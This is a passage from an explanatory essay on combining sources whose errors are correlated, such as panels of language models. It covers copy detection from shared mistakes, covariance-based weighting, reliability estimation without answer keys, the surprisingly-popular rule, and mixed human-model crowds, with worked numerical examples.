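AI could also increase the number of independent checks. Scientists seldom repeat one another's work, partly because a replication takes months and earns less credit than a discovery. A model can rerun a published analysis in hours, try it with different assumptions, and check the code for mistakes. Large comparisons of analysts used to require dozens of willing teams, but one researcher can now run a version with AI agents. Lower research costs could also make it worthwhile to study a rare disease or a small town's archive.

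Some evidence supports this view. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues put most of the time they saved back into research and reported more insights across fields, but they also reported a tilt toward safer questions. In *IdeaTaste*, the AI proposals that had no counterpart in human papers received the worst ratings, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas and not neglected opportunities. These ratings are not decisive, because expert reviewers may share a distaste for unfamiliar approaches, and a risky question can be worth asking even if it will probably fail.

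What researchers choose to do depends on rewards as well as on how much effort AI saves. Hao and colleagues describe rewards that went to scientists whose work clustered in areas where data were already plentiful. A funder who wanted AI to widen the range of research could pay for new measurements in areas where data are scarce, since AI saves the least effort there.

The value of a replication also depends on which parts of the original study it repeats. Rerunning an analysis on the original data can reveal a programming error but not an unusual sample or a faulty instrument, which a new experiment can reveal. If the same AI model repeats an analysis on the same data, its agreement with the original result is largely predictable and adds little evidence.

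Disagreement between a model and a published result is more useful than agreement. Suppose a model reruns 1,000 published analyses and gets a different answer in 50. People can read the code for those 50 and find out which answer is right, whatever mistakes the model tends to make. Some of the other 950 results could still be wrong, because the model can make the same mistake as the original analysis.

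## Measuring dependence and combining sources in spite of it

Someone who suspects that several sources share mistakes can still do better than counting how many agree. They can first trace each claim to its origin, test the sources on questions with known answers, and estimate how their errors correlate, then decide which sources to use and how much weight to give each. Some statistical methods avoid the testing by relying on an assumption that shared errors often violate.

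### Tracing claims to their origins

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread across many sources. United had gone bankrupt in 2002. In September 2008 a newspaper's website displayed an old article about that bankruptcy without a date, Google News listed it as new, and a research firm passed it on to traders through Bloomberg. The share price fell by about three-quarters within minutes, although every report came from that one article.

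To trace a claim, a reader looks for the earliest dated version and asks what its author relied on, such as a document, a measurement or another web page. If ten pages all trace back to one article, they count as one source, except where somebody along the way checked the claim.

Provenance records can help with some of this. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies back a standard called Content Credentials, which attaches to a file a signed record of the camera or program that made it and any later edits. The signature makes tampering detectable, but the record is lost when someone copies the text into a new page. A person combining sources also needs to know where a claim came from, which a file's history may not show. If the hotel owner retypes the clock tower's false date from a chatbot, the new file will have an accurate record of human authorship. Footnotes, web archives and edit histories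 are usually more useful for tracing claims, and Wikipedia's edit history exposed the "Brazilian aardvark".

Detectors of AI text are a weaker aid. Suppose 35% of new pages contain AI text, and a detector catches 72% of those pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, as in some of the English tests described earlier. About 97% of the flagged pages would contain AI text, but so would 13% of the unflagged ones. Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the facts came from the model or from the person who used it, so a flagged page should be checked for a common origin with other sources rather than discarded.

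### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can reveal that sources have a common origin, even when the sources don't disclose it. A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on the right answer but rarely on the same wrong one. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, used this observation to develop a method for detecting copying.

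Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a source is wrong when it supplies its own answer, and $n$ the number of equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon^2/n$. If one of them copies a share $c$ of its answers from the other, the probability is $c\varepsilon + (1-c)\varepsilon^2/n$. Dividing the second expression by the first shows how much one shared mistake raises the odds of copying:

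$$1-c+\frac{cn}{\varepsilon} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $c = 0.8$ and $n = 100$, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, a shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by five. Suppose two bookshops list authors for the same ten books, and the odds of copying start at 1 to 4. If the shops agree on eight correct entries and differ on two, the odds against copying are about 23 to 1. If one of the eight shared entries is wrong, the odds become 14 to 1 in favour of copying.

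A shared mistake is strong evidence of dependence only if the mistake is rare. If three-quarters of wrong answers go to one tempting option, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of dependence by about 7 instead of 400. Two language models citing the same non-existent book is therefore much stronger evidence of a connection than two models repeating a popular misconception. The formula also gives a high probability of dependence when two sources copied a third rather than each other, much like models trained on the same page.

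Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn depends on knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues solve this by repeatedly updating each estimate from the other. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about everyone, but a faulty source and its two copiers outvote it on three researchers. At first the method also assigns a probability of 0.87 to a link between the correct source and an independent but less accurate one, because they agree on three entries. Once the method has discounted the copied votes, those three entries look correct, and the probability falls to 0.18. The faulty source and its copiers end up with about 1.25 votes between them, which corrects two of the three mistakes. Giving more accurate sources more weight corrects the last.

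Dong and colleagues ran a larger test on 24,364 author listings for computer science books from 877 online bookshops. They checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71% |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy, ignoring copying | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, and counting similar names as partial agreement | 89% |

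A plain vote among the ten most-copied shops was right for 58% of the books, so being widely copied was not a sign of quality. In simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a plain vote, because copied sources agree with one another and so look accurate.

Copiers that add enough material of their own can escape detection. In one simulation, it took about 500 colluding sources to overturn a single true value when they copied 80% of their other answers from their leader, but only six when they copied half. A language model that rewrites an article and adds details from elsewhere may pass as independent in the same way.

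### Testing the sources

Test questions should resemble the ones that matter, and their answers should be new to the sources. Douven asked 15 language models for the probability that various statements about events were true. On a set that included events from before some models' training ended, the average forecast of five small models had an error 36% larger than that of ten leading commercial models. On 94 questions settled after training had ended for all of them, the difference was only 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from second place to ninth. Choosing a panel based on the first set would have partly rewarded models for remembering answers.

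Small test sets also make these estimates imprecise. With 100 questions, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time can easily be off by 8 percentage points, and the measured correlation between two models' errors by about 0.2. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so some will look unusually independent by chance. Recording the wrong answers themselves, not just which questions each model missed, makes it easier to tell a shared false belief from a hard question.

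### Weighting correlated estimates

Suppose three unbiased estimates each have an error variance of 1. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C's are independent of both. An equal-weight mean counts the nearly duplicated opinion twice. To find better weights, give A and B a weight of $w$ each and C the remaining $1-2w$. The variance of the result is

$$2w^2 + 2(0.9)w^2 + (1-2w)^2 = 3.8w^2 + (1-2w)^2 .$$

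It is smallest when $7.6w = 4(1-2w)$, which gives $w \approx 0.26$. A and B should therefore get about 0.26 each and C about 0.49, nearly as much as the other two together.

The best weights reduce the variance only slightly, from 0.53 with equal weights to 0.49. They keep the duplicate from overwhelming C, but they can't add a third independent opinion. If the correlation of 0.9 was a mistake and A and B were really independent, these weights would give a variance of 0.37, compared with 0.33 for equal weights. That increase is about as large as the reduction these weights achieve when the correlation is real.

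For any number of unbiased sources, one puts their variances and covariances into a table $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix. The best weights are

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Yu and colleagues, who apply this classical result to repeated answers from a language model, point out that equal weights are best exactly when every row of the table has the same sum. That holds for repeated answers to one prompt, since no answer is more redundant than another. In the example, the rows for A and B add up to 1.9 and the row for C to 1.

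The best weight for a source can be negative. Suppose a good source has an error variance of 1, a poor one has an error variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 1.33 and −0.33, which reduce the error variance of the combined estimate to 0.8. The shared error affects the poor source more, so when its estimate is higher than the good source's, the good source's estimate is probably too high as well. But weights that add up to 1 cannot remove a bias that all the sources share equally.

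Votes need a different formula. If voters are independent and there are $K$ possible answers, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best weight for a voter with accuracy $x$ is

$$\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x} .$$

On a yes-or-no question, a voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Two of the weaker voters can then no longer outvote one stronger voter, so a group of these three is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% under a plain majority vote. These weights still don't account for correlation, and calculating them requires an estimate of each voter's accuracy.

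### Choosing the members of a panel

If each model costs money to run, it may be better to leave some out. Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models is the best policy when their errors are independent. When they aren't, what matters is how much a candidate adds to the models already chosen. One can measure this in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If models are equally reliable on true and false statements, the added information is the sum of three terms:

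$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S) .$$

The first term measures how much the candidate's answer $X_j$ alone tells us about the truth $Y$. The second subtracts the overlap between the candidate's answers and those of the chosen models, $X_S$. Because accurate models overlap partly by being right, the last term adds back some of that overlap, according to how strongly the candidate's errors $E_j$ depend on the chosen models' errors $E_S$.

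In this example, the panel already contains one model that is right 80% of the time on a balanced set of statements.

| Candidate | Information on its own | Overlap in answers | Dependence between errors | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, error correlation of 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.657 | 0.401 | 0.022 |
| 70% accurate, independent errors | 0.119 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.077 |

The less accurate candidate adds more than three times as much as the more accurate one. Turkmen and colleagues build a panel by adding the most informative remaining model at each step. On tests of medical knowledge, general knowledge and film reviews, this worked better than picking the most accurate models. Adding one model at a time can miss a pair that is useful only together. The method also needs a record of right and wrong answers, and no choice of members removes the error floor when models share a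 cause of error.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Known answers are hard to obtain, so many researchers try to estimate each source's reliability from the sources' answers alone. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each source makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to weight the votes, revises the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

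Agreement rates show why this can work. If two independent sources are right on shares $x_i$ and $x_j$ of yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true, they agree on a share $a_{ij}$ such that

$$2a_{ij}-1 = (2x_i-1)(2x_j-1) .$$

Three sources give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies without knowing any of the correct answers. The equations also have a second solution, in which each source's accuracy and error rate are swapped, so the method requires assuming that the sources are usually right.

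Suppose A and B are each right 60% of the time and C is right 80% of the time. If all three were independent, A and B would agree on 52% of questions. But they share a cause of error and agree on 90%, while each still agrees with C on 56%. Solving the equations gives an estimated accuracy of 95% for A and B and 57% for C. A and B's shared mistakes raise their estimates, and C, the most accurate source, gets the lowest estimate because it often disagrees with them.

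Real panels have the same weakness. Kohli found that this kind of reweighting made a panel of nine judges less accurate. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining verdicts from 11 to 20 fairly small language models. The Dawid-Skene method did worse than a plain majority vote on three of six datasets. On two of those three, its accuracy was about 55%, compared with 70% for the majority vote.

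CARE allows for hidden influences that affect several judges at once, such as a bias toward long answers. It first separates direct links between particular judges from patterns that run through the whole panel. One of those patterns should be answer quality, and the others are shared confounders. One version of CARE assumes that the strongest pattern is quality and weights the judges accordingly. Another sorts the judges into three groups that seem independent once the hidden influences are fixed, and uses how the groups vary together to recover both quality and confounders. On a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which supports the idea that length influenced the judges.

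CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical scores. Its largest improvement was 26.8% over a majority vote, but a plain average was only about 9% behind CARE on the same dataset. On the other six datasets, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method five times, but the versions sometimes differed widely in accuracy. On a set of human preferences between online comments, one was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote. A user without known answers to check against might have picked the less accurate one.

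The assumption about quality is also hard to check from the scores. If every judge's scores depend more on length than on quality, length will be the strongest pattern, and CARE will rate longer answers higher. Zhao and colleagues propose correcting this with a small set of answers that people have rated.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Another approach is to have people predict how others will answer as well as give their own answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted.

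In a simplified version, 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% say yes although it isn't. People know these percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital. Those who say yes think it fairly likely that it is, so they expect 86% of people to say yes. Those who say no expect 71%. The actual share, 67%, is lower than either group expects, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know why others get it wrong, so they predict that many will say yes.

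Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It helped most on state capitals, where it nearly halved the errors, and less on general knowledge, where it cut them by 14%. It also helped art professionals recognise expensive works. Because they all knew that most art is cheap, a typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, and a majority of them recognised this only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from half to about a quarter.

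The rule fails when the crowd's evidence is incomplete or misleading. If nobody had heard of Harrisburg, there would be no informed minority to vote against expectations. A follow-up, *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), guarantees only that infinitely many ideal respondents would find the right answer if the world contained sufficient evidence for it. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) also identifies cases where knowing people's predictions doesn't improve the decision.

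Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models by calculating the predictions from how often models agree. They proved that the right answer's average lead is no larger under this rule than under a plain majority vote. But their main model assumes that the language models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, which leaves no common misconception for the rule to correct. The result therefore doesn't show how well the rule would work on questions that mislead most models. To correct the majority on such a question, the rule would need a minority of models that answer correctly, and no such minority exists when every model is wrong.

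### Panels of language models

Combining different models can help when their biases point in different directions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the weights of people and objects, and the prices of products, from photographs. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third too high, and the median was closer than any of them. On average, the median of the three models' estimates beat 68% of individual guesses. Increasing the randomness of each model's answers brought no significant benefit, since it leaves that model's bias in place.

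Douven examined whether weights learned from past questions can beat such simple rules. He trained two methods on 160 older questions and tested them on the 94 that were new to every model. He scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Logistic regression, which learns a fixed weight for each model, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both beat each of the 15 models and the plain mean, which scored 0.313.

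Much of that gain may have little to do with combining independent opinions. A forecaster who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, better than the plain mean and the neural network. The models were overconfident, so any method that pulled their forecasts towards 50% would have improved the score. One simple formula in the study uses the difference between the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%. It scored 0.243.

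The learned weights added some information. Given one true and one false statement, logistic regression assigned the true one a higher probability 63% of the time, while the plain mean did no better than chance. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, as expected if the method was using some models to cancel errors in others. The size of a model's weight was related to how uncorrelated its errors were (a correlation of 0.48) but hardly at all to its accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, these correlations are rough.

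Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) compared a crowd of 12 models with 925 people in a forecasting tournament. According to Talebirad and colleagues, the two crowds' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable on 31 questions. A sample this small can rule out a large difference but not a modest one.

Douven found a much larger gap when he compared models with a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. On the date the last model's training ended, the market's error was half that of the models' average forecast. Traders react to one another and to news, while the people in the tournament and the models gave separate forecasts at a single point in time.

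Even when models and people are equally accurate, the gain from combining their forecasts depends on how correlated their errors are. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts removes a quarter of the expected squared error if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but only 5% if the correlation is 0.9.

### Mixed crowds of people and models

One experiment comes close to separating the benefit of independence from the benefit of better members. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025), people and 18 language models judged whether news headlines were real. The headlines were about men and women, young and old people, or white and African American people. Half were genuine, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the two groups. The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%.

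The models' errors were much more alike than the people's. The average similarity was 0.86 between two models and 0.39 between two people, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the maximum). This measure runs higher than an ordinary correlation, so it can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number of sources. The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight.

| Members | Plain average | One learned weight per member | Learned weights that vary by topic |
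|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Models with the best scores on a general knowledge test | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| Those models and people | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

Replacing strong models with people lowers the average member's accuracy, so the improvement in the bottom row must come from people and models making different errors. But when Abels and Lenaerts picked the models at random, adding people lowered the plain average's accuracy from 65.2% to 64.1%. Better weights contributed more to the improvement than mixing people with models did, and the method had to learn those weights from headlines whose status the researchers already knew.

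Averaging also revealed a shared bias. Fewer than half the models individually showed a significant gender bias on the altered headlines, but the average across all models did, because the models were biased in the same direction and averaging reduced the noise that had hidden this.

### Why some answers must come from outside

No calculation can find a shared error from the sources' answers alone. Suppose nine models answer 100 questions and all agree on 60. Those 60 answers might all be right, or ten might be wrong because every model learned the same falsehoods. The answers would be identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the answers must give the same result in both and be wrong in one. Information about how the models usually behave can make one case more probable, but someone has to get that information by checking models' answers against the truth.

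Checking a modest number of unanimous answers can narrow the range of plausible error rates. If one in ten were wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain no errors only 4% of the time. Choosing at random matters because people tend to check answers that look doubtful, and a shared error usually looks like a settled fact. The result applies only to questions like those in the sample, so a panel that does well on world history may still do badly on the history of a small town.

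The other option is a source that the common cause doesn't reach, such as a measurement, an archive that nobody has put online, or a proof checker. It need not be perfect. Suppose an outside expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, with errors unrelated to the panel's, and agrees with the panel's verdict on 74% of a large set. If the panel is right on a share $x$ of them, then

$$0.8x + 0.2(1-x) = 0.74 ,$$

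so $x$ is 90%. The expert makes twice as many mistakes as the panel but can still measure how often the panel is wrong. If the expert has been asking the same models, the two will agree more often and the panel will look better than it is. And the figure of 80% has to come from somewhere, which in practice means from questions whose answers someone already knows.
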